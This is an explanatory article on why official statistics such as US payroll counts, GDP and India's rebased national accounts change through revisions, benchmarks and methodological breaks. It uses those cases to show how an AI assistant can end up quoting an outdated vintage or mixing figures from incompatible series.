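# How AI assistants should handle revised, disputed or methodologically changed official statistics

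## Why does one official statistic have several values?

In January 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *The Employment Situation* (2026), its monthly release on jobs, that the United States had added 584,000 jobs in 2025. The February release changed the total to 181,000, and since the March release the monthly figures have added up to 116,000. The bureau will probably revise the total again in February 2027, through a procedure it runs every year.

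Official statistics are the figures on output, prices, work, population and poverty that public bodies compile and publish. People want these figures before complete data are available, so a statistical office (the public body responsible) publishes a first estimate from the data it has, then replaces it as more come in. It also sometimes changes its methods, which can change figures for years long past. People now ask AI assistants (language models that answer questions with or without search and other tools) many of the questions they used to look up with a search engine or in a yearbook. An assistant that answers "584,000" is repeating an official figure that the office has since replaced twice.

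### Two dates for every figure

A published figure has a reference period (the month, quarter or year it describes) and a publication date. A vintage is the whole series as it stood on a given publication date. The notation y(t, v) denotes the value for reference period t in vintage v.

In October 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that the country had gained 29,000 payroll jobs in September. The bureau raised this estimate to 60,000 on 6 November. On 4 December it cut the estimate to 3,000, as EconoTimes reported in *U.S. Payroll Data Put Combined September-October Gain at 147,000* (2026). The December release also contained the first estimate for November, a loss of 6,000 jobs. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) led with that loss.

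| Reference period | October vintage | 6 November vintage | 4 December vintage |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | +133,000 | +186,000 | no new estimate |
| September 2026 | +29,000 | +60,000 | +3,000 |
| October 2026 | | +165,000 | +144,000 |
| November 2026 | | | −6,000 |

Each row is the revision history of one month, and each column is one vintage. Headlines mostly report first estimates, which run down the diagonal, so someone who follows only the headlines sees neither a month's revisions nor a complete vintage. The first estimates for September to November add up to 188,000 jobs, while the December vintage gives 141,000 for the same three months.

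A revision is the difference between a later and an earlier value for the same reference period, y(t, v₂) − y(t, v₁). September's revision is −57,000 if v₁ is the November vintage and −26,000 if v₁ is the October one. Both figures are correct, so a writer who mentions "the revision" has to name the vintages.

When comparing two periods, t varies but v must stay fixed, so both figures must come from the same release. In February 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics put payrolls at 158,497,000 for December and 158,627,000 for January, a gain of 130,000. A month earlier it had put December at 159,526,000. Subtracting that older December figure from the newer January one gives a false loss of 899,000 jobs, even though both figures are official.

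Some values are missing from every vintage. The 2025 US government shutdown prevented October's household survey, the source of the unemployment rate, so there is no October rate to revise. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculated its 2025 annual averages from the other eleven months and warned that they are "not strictly comparable" with other years.

### How the payroll count comes about

The payroll count is a good number to follow through production because it passes through nearly every stage at which a statistic can change.

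The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates payroll jobs from a monthly survey of about 119,000 businesses and government agencies, which together have some 622,000 worksites and about 26 percent of all nonfarm payroll jobs, according to its technical note. It asks them how many people were on the payroll in the pay period that includes the 12th of the month. The bureau picks employers at random within states, industries and size classes and keeps them in the survey for at least two years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Current Employment Survey Monthly Revisions*. Only employers that report two months in a row count towards the estimate of monthly change.

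Another reason is the publication deadline. US federal policy asks agencies to publish as soon as practicable after the reference period. Manning and Mance, two Bureau of Labor Statistics staff, write in *Recent Developments in Current Employment Statistics* that this leaves 9 to 16 days to collect data for the payroll survey. Some employers cannot answer in that time. A company that pays monthly may not have finished its pay period, and some large firms that report centrally miss the cut-off when processing begins before the 1st of the month.

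Reports keep arriving for another six weeks, and the bureau uses them in two further estimates, one in each of the next two months. It also redoes the seasonal adjustment, the calculation that removes regular yearly swings such as the drop of about 20 percent in education payrolls when the spring term ends. Each new month of data shifts the estimated seasonal pattern a little, and the bureau applies the new pattern to the latest three months. Late reports and seasonal adjustment can have effects of similar size. In a slide presentation, the Bureau of Labor Statistics attributed half of one combined revision of +56,000 jobs to additional reports and half to seasonal adjustment. In the same slides, it put the standard error of the monthly change at about 82,000 jobs for the initial estimate and 73,000 for the next one, so the late reports add some information, but not a huge amount.

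After the second of these updates, the bureau calls the estimate "final". This means only that the bureau has stopped adding survey reports for that month. The figure can still change at the yearly benchmark.

The sample also misses the newest companies, and waiting for late reports does not fix this. The bureau draws its sample from unemployment insurance tax records, and a new firm takes 7 to 9 months to appear there. Manning and Mance put the total delay at a year or more, including the time needed to select and enrol the firm. Closures are also hard to detect, because a company that has shut down rarely reports it and at first looks the same as one that is merely late.

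So the bureau models openings and closings in two steps. First, it leaves known closures out of the sample's job losses and treats the closed firms as if they had grown at the same rate as the surviving ones. If the surviving firms grew by 1 percent, a closed firm with 100 workers is counted as having 101. These imputed jobs stand in for jobs at new firms that the survey does not capture, and the bureau says this step covers most of the net effect. Second, it estimates the remainder with an ARIMA model, a standard method that forecasts a series from its own past values, fitted to five years of actual openings and closings. Since the January 2026 figures, the model has also used current survey information every month. When firms start opening or closing at an unusual rate, a model of this kind will tend to be wrong in the same direction for months, and the monthly updates contain little information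 that could correct it.

Once a year the bureau corrects for that with a benchmark, which replaces its survey estimate for March with a nearly complete count from the unemployment insurance records that almost all employers file. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026) reports that this lowered the number of payroll jobs for March 2025 by 862,000. The bureau then spreads the difference over the preceding months. By a rule of thumb in the labour economist Guy Berger's *The Preliminary Benchmark Revision Estimate* (2026), a revision of 960,000 moves each of the twelve monthly changes up to March by about 80,000. The bureau also recalculates later months from the new level and applies new seasonal factors to the previous five years.

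The bureau announces a preliminary version of the benchmark revision about half a year before it changes the series. On 28 August 2026, it estimated that the revision would lower the March 2026 figure by 79,000 jobs. *Jobs Revisions Show Small Loss, Manufacturing Among Big Losers* (Baker, 2026) contrasts this with the much larger cuts of the two previous years. The official series will still contain the old values until February 2027, even though the bureau has said they are probably somewhat too high.

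The insurance count used as the benchmark is more complete than the survey, but that does not make it correct. Berger thinks the large revision for March 2025 happened mainly because firms gave different job numbers to the survey and to the insurance system, and he does not know which were right.

### Kinds of change, and disputes

The payroll count shows three ways in which a figure can change after publication. Other statistics add three more.

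| Kind of change | What the office does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Routine revision | Adds data that arrived after the last estimate | September 2026 job growth goes from 29,000 to 60,000 |
| Benchmark revision | Corrects survey estimates to a more complete source, on a schedule | March 2025 payrolls fall by 862,000 |
| Seasonal readjustment | Recalculates the yearly pattern that it removes from the raw data | The November 2025 unemployment rate goes from 4.6 to 4.5 percent |
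| Correction of an error | Repairs a mistake in the data or the calculation | Hypothetical: an office finds that it counted one company's staff twice |
| Rebasing | Moves the series to a new base year, usually with new sources and methods | Hypothetical: an office that valued output at 2015 prices switches to 2020 prices |
| Change of definition | Alters what the figure counts | Hypothetical: an office that counted workers from age 16 starts at 15 |

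The unemployment example is the purest of these because the rate changed without any household changing its answer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics updated its seasonal factors at the end of the year, which moved the rate by a tenth of a point in four of the ten months it had published but did not change the unadjusted data. The bureau revises the payroll count in the two months after publication but does not revise the unemployment rate on that schedule, although both appear in the same release. A rule such as "US job figures change twice after publication" is therefore right for the payroll count but wrong for the unemployment rate.

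In practice, different kinds of change arrive together. The release of 11 February 2026 combined a benchmark revision, new seasonal factors, the usual late reports and the change to the model of business openings and closings. The benchmark revision also included a reconstruction of two banking series, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported separately as 1,000 of the 862,000 jobs. Nobody could have worked this out from the old and new totals without the metadata, the information attached to a figure about its unit, definition, source, status and publication date.

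Rebasing and changes of definition often cause a break in series, a point where earlier values stop being directly comparable with later ones. New methods and changes of coverage can also cause one. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' household survey has a break at January 2026, when the bureau adopted new population estimates and, following its usual practice, did not revise the figures for earlier months. In the published figures, employment fell by 895,000 from December to January. According to the bureau, it rose by 537,000 when the effect of the new population estimates is removed.

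In a dispute, someone denies that a figure is right, but the denial doesn't change the value in any vintage. President Donald Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in August 2025 after a jobs report that lowered the gains of earlier months, according to the Washington Examiner's *Payroll jobs number revised down by over a million for 2025*. The revisions in that report changed the official values, and the quarrel over them was a separate event. Disputes can also be quiet and technical, like Berger's doubt about the insurance records. If a critic turns out to be right, the office may publish a correction, which would change the value. Until then, the official value stays the same, and the dispute is about whether to believe it.

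### Where an assistant gets its figure

An AI assistant can take a figure from its training data or from documents and databases that it consults while answering, and either can hold an old vintage. A model's training data contain little or nothing from after a date called its training cutoff, so a model with a cutoff in late January 2026 can have seen only 584,000 as the bureau's total for 2025. A later cutoff helps only partly, because the model will then have read all the successive values, often in articles that do not mention a vintage, and first estimates probably appear most often because they make the news. Looking the figure up gets around the cutoff, but documents can be out of date too. The January 2026 jobs release gives the number of employed people as 164,520,000. In March the bureau lowered this to 163,097,000 in its database and announced that the January release "will not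 be reissued", so an assistant that opens the release on the bureau's website finds the old number. The bureau also directs readers to the same web address for its benchmark article each year, and a search tool that saved the page in 2025 may still return *BLS Establishment Survey National Estimates Revised to Incorporate March 2024 Benchmarks* (2025), which is a year out of date. A live database avoids both problems, but one that keeps only the latest vintage does not show what the office had reported in January.

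## How large are revisions, and how reliable is a first estimate?

Analysts usually judge a first estimate by averaging many past revisions, because a single revision is not enough. The two ways of calculating this average can give very different answers.

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces, and regularly studies its own revisions. Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf (2024), in *Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components*, the latest edition of that study, write a revision as R(t) = L(t) − E(t), the later value minus the earlier one. For n reference periods:

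- mean revision = [R(1) + … + R(n)] / n
- mean absolute revision = [|R(1)| + … + |R(n)|] / n

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) explains in its *Technical information* that the mean revision measures bias, a tendency to revise mostly up or mostly down, while the mean absolute revision measures size. In February 2026, for example, BLS revised its estimates of monthly job gains for September to December 2025 by −32,000, +33,000, −15,000 and −2,000. These add up to −16,000, so the mean revision is −4,000. Without their signs, they add up to 82,000, so the mean absolute revision is 20,500. The mean alone understates the size of the revisions because the increases and decreases partly cancel out.

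Statisticians also use the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean revision. It gives large revisions more weight, and is about 24,000 here.

For all twelve months of 2025, the mean revision was −33,600 and the mean absolute revision was 39,100. The two are close in size because eleven of the twelve revisions were downward, so little cancelled out and the revisions total −403,000.

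### How 584,000 jobs became 181,000

That sum is the cut to total job growth for 2025, from 584,000 to 181,000. The same release also cut the number of jobs in March 2025 by 898,000. Both cuts are correct, because the first is to the change over a year and the second is to the level in a single month. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published old and new levels for each month of 2025, and subtracting January's change from January's level gives the December 2024 levels.

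| | Before February 2026 | February 2026 | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs in December 2024 | 158,942,000 | 158,316,000 | −626,000 |
| Jobs in March 2025 | 159,275,000 | 158,377,000 | −898,000 |
| Jobs in December 2025 | 159,526,000 | 158,497,000 | −1,029,000 |
| Change during 2025 | +584,000 | +181,000 | −403,000 |

According to the new figures, the old series was 626,000 jobs too high at the start of 2025 and 1,029,000 too high at the end. Only the difference, 403,000, is subtracted from job growth for 2025. The 898,000 is the gap in March 2025, and most of it dates from 2024. Adding 898,000 and 403,000 would count the revision for January to March 2025 twice.

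How many of the missing jobs belong to 2024 and how many to 2025 is partly a matter of convention, because nobody measured the split. The benchmark corrects the level for March but adds little information about the months before it. *BLS Benchmark Revisions* (Pinheiro and Quinlan, 2026) describes how BLS phases in the March revision linearly, applying one-twelfth of it to the previous April, two-twelfths to May, and so on. December gets nine-twelfths, which for a revision of 862,000 is 646,500. That is close to the 626,000 in the table, and new seasonal factors probably explain the difference.

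The 862,000 is the same March revision before seasonal adjustment. BLS compares the unadjusted survey estimate with the unadjusted count, then recalculates the seasonal factors. That recalculation lowered the adjusted level by another 36,000. Comparisons between years should use the same version. For March 2024, the revision was −598,000 unadjusted and −589,000 adjusted, according to BLS (2025). Baker compares the adjusted 898,000 with the unadjusted 598,000, which makes little difference here but could matter in a year when the two versions differ more.

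The preliminary estimates for both benchmarks were too large. BLS's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2025) put the March 2025 revision at a cut of 911,000 jobs, 49,000 more than the final cut. The previous year's preliminary cut was 818,000 (Congressional Research Service, 2025), 220,000 more than the final one.

This makes the preliminary revision of −79,000 for March 2026 rather uncertain, and it won't enter the series until February 2027. A change like the one in the 2024 benchmark would make it positive. The total also combines larger revisions that partly offset each other. BLS's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026) revises private employment down by 178,000 and government employment up by 99,000. Within the private sector, it revises retail down by 154,600 and transportation and warehousing up by 135,100.

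The later fall in the 2025 total, from 181,000 to 116,000, came from December alone. In March 2026, BLS revised December's figure from a gain of 48,000 jobs to a loss of 17,000, as Axios' *U.S. economy unexpectedly sheds 92,000 jobs in February* (2026) and Fox Business' *US economy shed 92,000 jobs in February, well below expectations* (2026) reported. If the final benchmark for March 2026 is also −79,000, the straight-line method will assign nine-twelfths of that reduction, about 59,000 jobs, to 2025. The 2025 total would then be about 57,000, before any change in seasonal factors. This is a projection from the published method, and an assistant shouldn't present it as an official figure.

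### Was the 2025 revision unusually large?

Whether the revision to March 2025 payrolls was unusually large depends on the comparison. It cut the number of payroll jobs by 0.5 percent, compared with an average revision of 0.2 percent over the previous ten years. Pinheiro and Quinlan look back to 1980 and find it only just outside the range of plus or minus 0.5 percent that BLS seems to treat as normal. Baker lists a cut of 902,000 jobs in 2009 and an increase of 752,000 in 2006, and notes that large revisions usually come at turning points in the economy.

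A revision can also be small relative to the level but large relative to the change. The 2025 revision was only half a percent of all jobs, but the same release removed more than two-thirds of the year's job growth. Decker (2026), in *Measuring Payroll Employment*, argues that payroll revisions tend to be small, and by his measure they are. Since 2004, annual revisions have averaged 0.3 percent of private employment, compared with 0.7 percent for GDP. But most people who ask about jobs want to know about growth, and the 2025 revision changed the answer to that question.

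The cause of a revision also affects whether the later figure is better. Decker attributes only 14 percent of this revision to the model of business openings and closings. In the large revisions of 2009, 2010 and 2012, that model's share averaged 82 percent. This time the survey was the main problem. Preliminary BLS research supports Berger's explanation. It found that firms had reported fewer workers to the insurance system than to the survey, and that firms that didn't answer the survey had fewer workers on the insurance records than firms that did. Baker suggests that employers may have included immigrants without work permits in their survey answers but left them out of their insurance filings. He points to hotels and restaurants, where the cut was 0.9 percent, but says a serious test would need more detailed data. If he is right, some of the jobs the benchmark removed were real.

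### GDP, consumer prices and a false revision

BEA publishes an advance estimate of GDP about 30 days after a quarter ends, a second estimate after 60 days and a third after 90. Annual updates follow each autumn, and a comprehensive update comes about every five years. The growth rates in the table are annualised, so they show how much the economy would grow in a year at that quarter's pace.

| Revision to real GDP growth | Mean absolute revision, percentage points |
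|---|---|
| Advance to second estimate | 0.47 |
| Advance to third estimate | 0.52 |
| Advance to latest estimate | 1.21 |
| Second to latest estimate | 1.18 |
| Third to latest estimate | 1.19 |

The advance-to-third figure covers 2000 to 2024 and comes from BEA (2026). The others come from the study by Fixler and colleagues, which covers 1999 to 2022.

Two more months of data move the estimate by about half a point but leave it almost as far from the latest figure as before. The most important information seems to come with the annual and comprehensive updates. Fixler and colleagues say that in earlier editions of their study the third estimate of GDP was more accurate than the second, and they link the change since then to government spending in the pandemic. BEA reports that early updates have shrunk by more than half since 2010–2014 and calls this improved reliability. Faster delivery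 of Census Bureau data since 2015 may well have helped. But these updates, from the advance to the third estimate, cover only the first 90 days, so they can't show whether today's estimates will prove closer to later figures than past ones did.

Fixler and colleagues also find that the advance estimate had the same sign as the latest one 97 percent of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds because the comparison uses nominal growth (not adjusted for inflation), which averaged 4.6 percent. Predicting growth every quarter would also have produced a good record.

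The standard deviation gives a more useful range. From the advance to the second estimate, the mean revision was 0.10 points and the standard deviation was 0.59. If revisions are normally distributed, 90 percent of them fall between −0.87 and +1.07 points (0.10 ± 1.645 × 0.59). In November 2026, BEA raised its estimate of third-quarter growth by 0.9 points, a revision that President Trump wanted investigated. The economist Menzie Chinn pointed out in Econbrowser's *Trump on Economic Statistics* (2026) that this is just under twice the mean absolute revision and therefore not extraordinary. Under the same assumption, a revision at least that far from the mean, in either direction, should occur in about one in six quarters.

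All these numbers measure reliability, meaning how closely successive estimates agree. Fixler and colleagues distinguish this from accuracy, which is closeness to the true value, and nobody observes the true value of GDP. A figure that is never revised can be perfectly reliable and still wrong. Decker makes this point about the unemployment rate, which has no benchmark revisions because there is no fuller count to compare it with.

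Revisions to consumer prices are frequent but relatively small, so how often a series is revised is a poor guide to how much it changes. Agyekum and Obese (2026), in *Forecasting in the Fog*, compared first and latest values of several US series since 2000, using growth over twelve months. They found that 97 percent of monthly consumer price index values changed at least once after publication, but the standard deviation of the revision to inflation was only 0.10 percentage points, against 0.40 for payroll growth.

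For GDP, however, they report much larger revisions than BEA does. Their standard deviation is 4.5 points and their largest revision is 15.1 points, which they associate with BEA's 2023 benchmark update. BEA's own standard deviation from advance to latest estimate is 1.56 points, even though it is for quarterly annualised growth, which varies much more than growth over a year.

The likely explanation is a change of base year. Suppose an economy produces 1,000 at 2015 prices and does not grow. The statistical office then switches to 2020 prices, which are 10 percent higher, and publishes 1,100 for the next year. Dividing the new first estimate by the old one gives growth of 10 percent. The latest vintage, which uses 2020 prices throughout, gives zero growth. The calculation therefore produces an apparent revision of −10 percentage points that the office never made.

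The signs of Agyekum and Obese's mean revisions fit this explanation. A later base year raises every value of real GDP, so mixing base years makes first estimates of growth look too high, and their mean GDP revision is −1.8 points. A later base year has the opposite effect on a price index, lowering the values for other years because the index equals 100 in the base year. Their mean revision for the PCE price index, a second measure of consumer prices, is +1.4 points. The results look sensible for payroll counts, which have no base year, and for the consumer price index, whose base year did not change.

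### News and noise

Even large revisions can be unpredictable. In *News or Noise?*, Mankiw and Shapiro (1986) proposed a way to check whether a revision could have been foreseen, based on two views of what a first estimate is.

On the "news" view, the statistical office has already made the best use of the information it had, so revisions reflect only new information and are uncorrelated with the first estimate. On the "noise" view, the first estimate is the later value plus a measurement error, so an unusually high first estimate probably contains a positive error and will tend to be revised down.

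To tell news from noise, researchers fit the equation R(t) = a + b·E(t) + error to past data, where R(t) is the revision and E(t) is the first estimate. Both a and b should be zero if revisions are news, and b should be negative if they are noise. Suppose growth averages 2 percent and a first estimate is 4 percent. If revisions are news, the best guess remains 4 percent. If they are noise, and measurement error makes up half the variance of first estimates, the figure should fall to 3 percent on average. Later figures should also vary more than first estimates if revisions are news, and less if they are noise.

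Mankiw and Shapiro concluded that revisions to US gross national product, the headline measure of output at the time, were mostly news. But Aruoba (2008), in *Data Revisions Are Not Well Behaved*, studied a wider set of US series and found that revisions did not average zero and that information available at first publication partly predicted them. A series can pass the simple test and still fail this broader one, because information other than the first estimate might predict a revision.

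Pinheiro and Quinlan tested whether past benchmark revisions to payrolls contain information about later ones, after accounting for unemployment and the payroll data already published. They ran the test for each benchmark release from 2010 to 2025. When they included revisions going back 26 months, the link was statistically significant at the 1 percent level every year, which means payroll revisions do not reflect only new information. When they used only the most recent twelve months of revisions, the link was weaker in recent years.

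Correcting payroll figures on this basis would be a mistake. Pinheiro and Quinlan report how strong the evidence for a link is, but not how much a correction would have improved the estimates. Over 1980 to 2025, the average benchmark revision to a monthly change was only −4,500 jobs, while the middle half of the revisions ran from −59,000 to +57,000. The average revision from the first estimate was slightly positive, at +6,800. Someone who expects downward revisions because of 2024 and 2025 is relying on two years of a record that goes back to 1980.

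### Speed and falling response

Statistical offices could avoid many revisions by publishing later, but BEA notes that GDP would appear only every five years if the agency waited for the Economic Census. The table above suggests that even waiting 90 days instead of 30 would barely bring the estimate of GDP growth closer to its eventual value.

Waiting a month after the first payroll estimate would bring in many more employer reports. According to Bureau of Labor Statistics slides, collection rates from 2020 to 2023 averaged 68 percent at the first estimate, 89 percent at the second and 93 percent at the third. Pinheiro and Quinlan put the recent rate at just above 55 percent for the first estimate and still above 93 percent for the third. The first estimate therefore uses less data than it did a few years ago, but the third is about as complete as before.

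But the collection rate counts only employers that have agreed to take part. Decker contrasts it with the response rate, which covers nearly the whole selected sample and has fallen markedly, as BLS has struggled to persuade businesses to join. Even with a collection rate of 93 percent, the estimates will overstate growth if the employers that never joined are growing more slowly than the rest, and that error stays in the series until the benchmark.

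Decker finds that revisions from first to third estimate averaged 0.065 percent of private employment in 2020–2025, more than double the 0.028 percent of 2015–2019. Late reports and other changes to the unadjusted data caused most of the revisions in 2025, but new seasonal factors accounted for about two-thirds in 2021–2024, so falling response explains only part of the increase. Pinheiro and Quinlan find no structural break in benchmark revisions since 1965. The two findings are compatible because the late 2010s were unusually calm, and Decker's figure for 2007–2009 is also 0.065 percent. Tests for a structural break also mostly look for a shift in the average, so they could miss revisions that have become larger in both directions.

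### What an assistant may infer from a first estimate

For GDP growth, the mean revision from advance to latest estimate is 0.00 points, so an assistant has no reason to adjust the first estimate up or down. But the standard deviation is 1.56 points, so if revisions are normally distributed, a first estimate of 2 percent has a 90 percent range of −0.6 to 4.6 percent. An assistant can therefore say that the economy probably grew, but not that it grew faster than in a quarter with a first estimate of 1.5 percent.

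More detailed figures need wider uncertainty ranges. The mean absolute revision from advance to latest estimate is 1.1 points for consumer spending but 8.3 points for business investment in structures. For GDP growth in individual states, BEA puts the average update at 1.9 points, nearly four times the average national revision from advance to third estimate. An assistant that knows only the revision record for headline GDP will be overconfident about these more detailed figures.

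Adding up monthly estimates doesn't necessarily make them more reliable either. Random errors partly cancel over a year, but BLS builds each month's payroll level on the previous one, so errors in the same direction accumulate until the benchmark. This is how twelve modest revisions lowered estimated job growth for 2025 by 403,000. An annual total that BLS has not yet benchmarked deserves more caution than its twelve monthly estimates might suggest.

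The first estimate for November 2026 was a loss of 6,000 jobs. Economists had expected a gain of 90,000, according to PBS News. The Bureau of Labor Statistics treats a monthly change as statistically significant only if it is at least about 122,000 jobs, and Decker's average for 2025 implies that the estimated payroll level typically changes by about 80,000 between the first and third estimates. An assistant can infer that payrolls changed little in November, but not whether they rose or fell.

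## What breaks when a base year, method or definition changes?

Averages of past revisions are useful when a statistical office revises a figure because it has more information, but much less so when it changes what it measures or how.

India's Ministry of Statistics and Programme Implementation moved GDP from the base year 2011-12 to 2022-23 on 27 February 2026. Its *Press Note on New Series of GDP Estimates with Base Year 2022-23* (2026) put nominal GDP for 2025-26 (India's fiscal year runs from April to March) at 345.47 trillion rupees, about 3 percent less than in the old series. The estimate of real growth, which excludes price changes, rose from 7.4 to 7.6 percent. Anyone who calculates growth from an old figure and a new one can get a rate that neither series supports.

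### What rebasing replaces

In the narrow sense, rebasing replaces only a set of prices. Real GDP is each year's output valued at base-year prices, so those prices act as weights. Suppose a country makes 10 phones and 100 sacks of grain in one year, and 20 phones and 100 sacks in the next. If a phone costs 10 and a sack costs 1 in the base year, real output rises from 200 to 300, or 50 percent. With a later base year in which a phone costs 4 and a sack costs 2, the same quantities give a rise from 240 to 280, or 17 percent.

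New base-year prices can't change nominal GDP, because nominal GDP uses each year's own prices. India's new series shows lower nominal GDP than the old one in every year that both cover, so something else must have changed too. MoSPI's press note lists new sources, better methods and wider coverage.

The most important new sources cover unincorporated businesses, such as small shops and workshops that are not registered companies. The old series measured them in occasional surveys and estimated the years between from those surveys' growth rates or from proxies. PIB's *Redefining Growth* (2026), an explainer from the government's press office, says that the new series measures their level every year, using two annual surveys. The new series also uses sales tax records more and estimates household spending on road transport from vehicle registrations.

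These changes affected industries differently. Value added is an industry's output minus the goods and services it uses up. For 2022-23, the new series lowered value added in trade, hotels, transport and communication by 26 percent, or 11.5 trillion rupees. It lowered GDP by only 7.7 trillion rupees because the estimates for other industries rose. The estimate for agriculture, for example, rose by 6.9 percent, partly because MoSPI added new fruits and vegetables and lowered its estimate of what farmers spend on electricity and diesel. Some changes only moved value from one industry to another. The old series credited everything a company produced to its main activity, while the new one divides it among the company's activities.

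Better coverage can also raise measured GDP. In November 2010, the Ghana Statistical Service moved its base year from 1993 to 2006, which raised nominal GDP for 2006 by about 60 percent. Nigeria's National Bureau of Statistics moved from 1990 to 2010 in April 2014, which raised nominal GDP for 2013 by 89 percent, from 42.4 to 80.2 trillion naira. The increase for 2010 was 60 percent. The gap between Nigeria's old and new series widened after 2010 because the old one largely missed fast-growing industries such as telecommunications and film. The 89 percent increase therefore applies only to 2013, and it reflects a change in measurement that made Nigerians no richer.

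### Why growth can rise when the level falls

The effect on growth depends on whether the gap between the two series changes over time. If k(t) is the new value for year t divided by the old one, then

1 + new growth = (1 + old growth) × k(t) / k(t−1).

If the new series is 4 percent lower in every year, k, the ratio of new to old, is always 0.96 and growth rates stay the same. India's k varied slightly from year to year.

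| Fiscal year | Nominal GDP, old series (trillion rupees) | Nominal GDP, new series | k | Nominal growth, old and new (%) | Real growth, old and new (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022-23 | 268.90 | 261.18 | 0.971 | | |
| 2023-24 | 301.23 | 289.84 | 0.962 | 12.0, 11.0 | 9.2, 7.2 |
| 2024-25 | 330.68 | 318.07 | 0.962 | 9.8, 9.7 | 6.5, 7.1 |
| 2025-26 | 357.1 | 345.47 | 0.967 | 8.0, 8.6 | 7.4, 7.6 |

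The first three old levels come from MoSPI's comparison. *India's GDP Rebase Shrinks the Denominator, Not the Dilemma* (Sinha, 2026) reports an old nominal growth rate of 8.0 percent, from which the fourth follows. The fourth level also agrees with the 357 trillion in *India National Accounts Revision* (Dani and Shrimal, 2026).

The new series lowered the level in all four years, but its effect on growth varied. Growth was revised down in 2023-24, when k dropped, and up in 2025-26, when k recovered slightly. In 2024-25, nominal growth barely changed, but real growth was revised up by 0.6 points because price growth was lower in the new series.

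The much-quoted change from 7.4 to 7.6 percent is the weakest evidence of the new method's effect. The 7.4 was the first advance estimate for a year that had not ended, and the 7.6 was the second, so the data and the method changed at the same time. The figures for 2024-25 have a similar problem because MoSPI replaced provisional estimates with detailed accounts in several industries. The cleanest comparison is probably 2023-24, for which the estimate of real growth fell by two percentage points.

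Ratios to GDP also change, even when only GDP is revised. A budget deficit of 15 trillion rupees would be 4.2 percent of the old GDP for 2025-26 and 4.3 percent of the new one. Sinha points out that debt and deficit ratios now look worse with no change in policy. Nigeria's rebasing instead cut the ratio of any given debt to 2013 GDP by 47 percent. Sometimes both parts of the ratio change. The estimate of India's household consumption for 2022-23 fell from 61.5 to 57.1 percent of GDP because MoSPI lowered consumption by far more than it lowered GDP.

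### Double deflation

The new series also changed how MoSPI removes price changes from value added in manufacturing and agriculture. Under single deflation, statisticians divide value added by one price index. Under double deflation, they adjust output and inputs with separate price indices, then subtract the adjusted inputs from the adjusted output. PIB's *Understanding Q1 2026-27 GDP Estimates* (2026) gives an example.

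| | Year 1 | Year 2, current prices | Price rise | Year 2, year 1 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1,000 | 1,200 | 10% | 1,091 |
| Inputs | 800 | 976 | 14% | 856 |
| Value added | 200 | 224 | | 235 |

Real value added grows by about 17 percent. Single deflation with the output index would give 224 / 1.10, or 204, which is growth of only 2 percent. The difference arises because most of the extra spending on inputs went on higher prices, so the quantity of inputs grew less than the spending did.

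The method doesn't always raise growth. If the two price rises were swapped, real value added would fall by 17 percent. The method is also sensitive to errors, because value added is a small difference between two large numbers. An input price rise of 15 percent instead of 14 would make growth 21 percent.

Real growth in Indian manufacturing in 2024-25 was 4.5 percent in the old series and 9.3 percent in the new one. Dani and Shrimal attribute about two points of the difference to faster nominal growth, which was revised from 6.3 to 8.3 percent, and the rest to prices. The old series implied that manufacturing prices rose 1.7 percent, while the new one implies that they fell 0.9 percent. They advise against reading the higher figure as a manufacturing revival, which seems right given how much of it depends on the price indexes. Pronab Sen, India's first chief statistician, has doubts about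 the new series more generally, according to Business Standard's *Methodology of new GDP series is questionable, says Pronab Sen* (2026).

In August 2026, MoSPI changed some of those indexes, replacing wholesale prices with a new producer price index in many industries, and added other new data. MoSPI's *National Accounts Statistics* (2026) shows that real growth was revised up by only 0.1 percentage points in each of the three years. The total is therefore less sensitive to such changes than the example might suggest, although figures for individual industries can still change more.

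Double deflation probably contributed little to the fall in nominal GDP, although Dani and Shrimal also hold it partly responsible. Nominal GDP was already 2.9 percent lower in 2022-23, the base year, when real and nominal values are the same by definition. The reasons MoSPI lists for that year are changes in sources, coverage and ratios.

### What happens when someone mixes the series

An assistant that looks up India's nominal GDP may well find the new figure for 2025-26, 345.47 trillion rupees, and take the old figure for 2024-25, 330.68 trillion, from an older article. Comparing the two gives growth of 4.5 percent. Using the new figure for 2024-25, 318.07 trillion, gives the correct rate of 8.6 percent. The opposite mistake, comparing the old figure for 2025-26 with the new one for 2024-25, gives about 12 percent.

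The new base-year prices make the error much larger for real GDP. Dani and Shrimal put real GDP for 2025-26 at 202 trillion rupees in the old series and 322 trillion in the new one, so mixing the two would give growth of around 70 percent, which almost anyone would notice. The nominal error is more dangerous because 4.5 percent is a plausible growth rate.

People also make the mistake of comparing figures from different series. After MoSPI published 88.27 trillion rupees for April to June 2026, the former finance secretary Subhash Chandra Garg said that growth had been only 2.6 percent, according to Free Press Journal's *Did India's GDP Really Grow By Just 2.6% In June Quarter?*. That is the increase from 86.05 trillion, the old-series value for the same quarter of 2025. News On AIR's *India’s real GDP growth rate rises to 7.8% in first quarter* (2026) gives the official rates as 10.3 percent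 nominal and 7.8 percent real. Headlines that set 2.6 against 7.8 added a second error by comparing a nominal rate with a real one.

MoSPI estimates a quarter's GDP by taking the level of a year earlier and extending it with indicators such as cement production and vehicle sales, so lowering last year's level also lowers this year's estimate. Had MoSPI kept last year's figure of 86.05 trillion and applied the same growth of 10.3 percent, it would have published about 95 trillion for this year, not 88.27 trillion. Garg's calculation therefore doesn't show that MoSPI made growth look better by lowering last year's GDP. This reasoning doesn't apply to a revision that affects only the earlier year, which does change growth.

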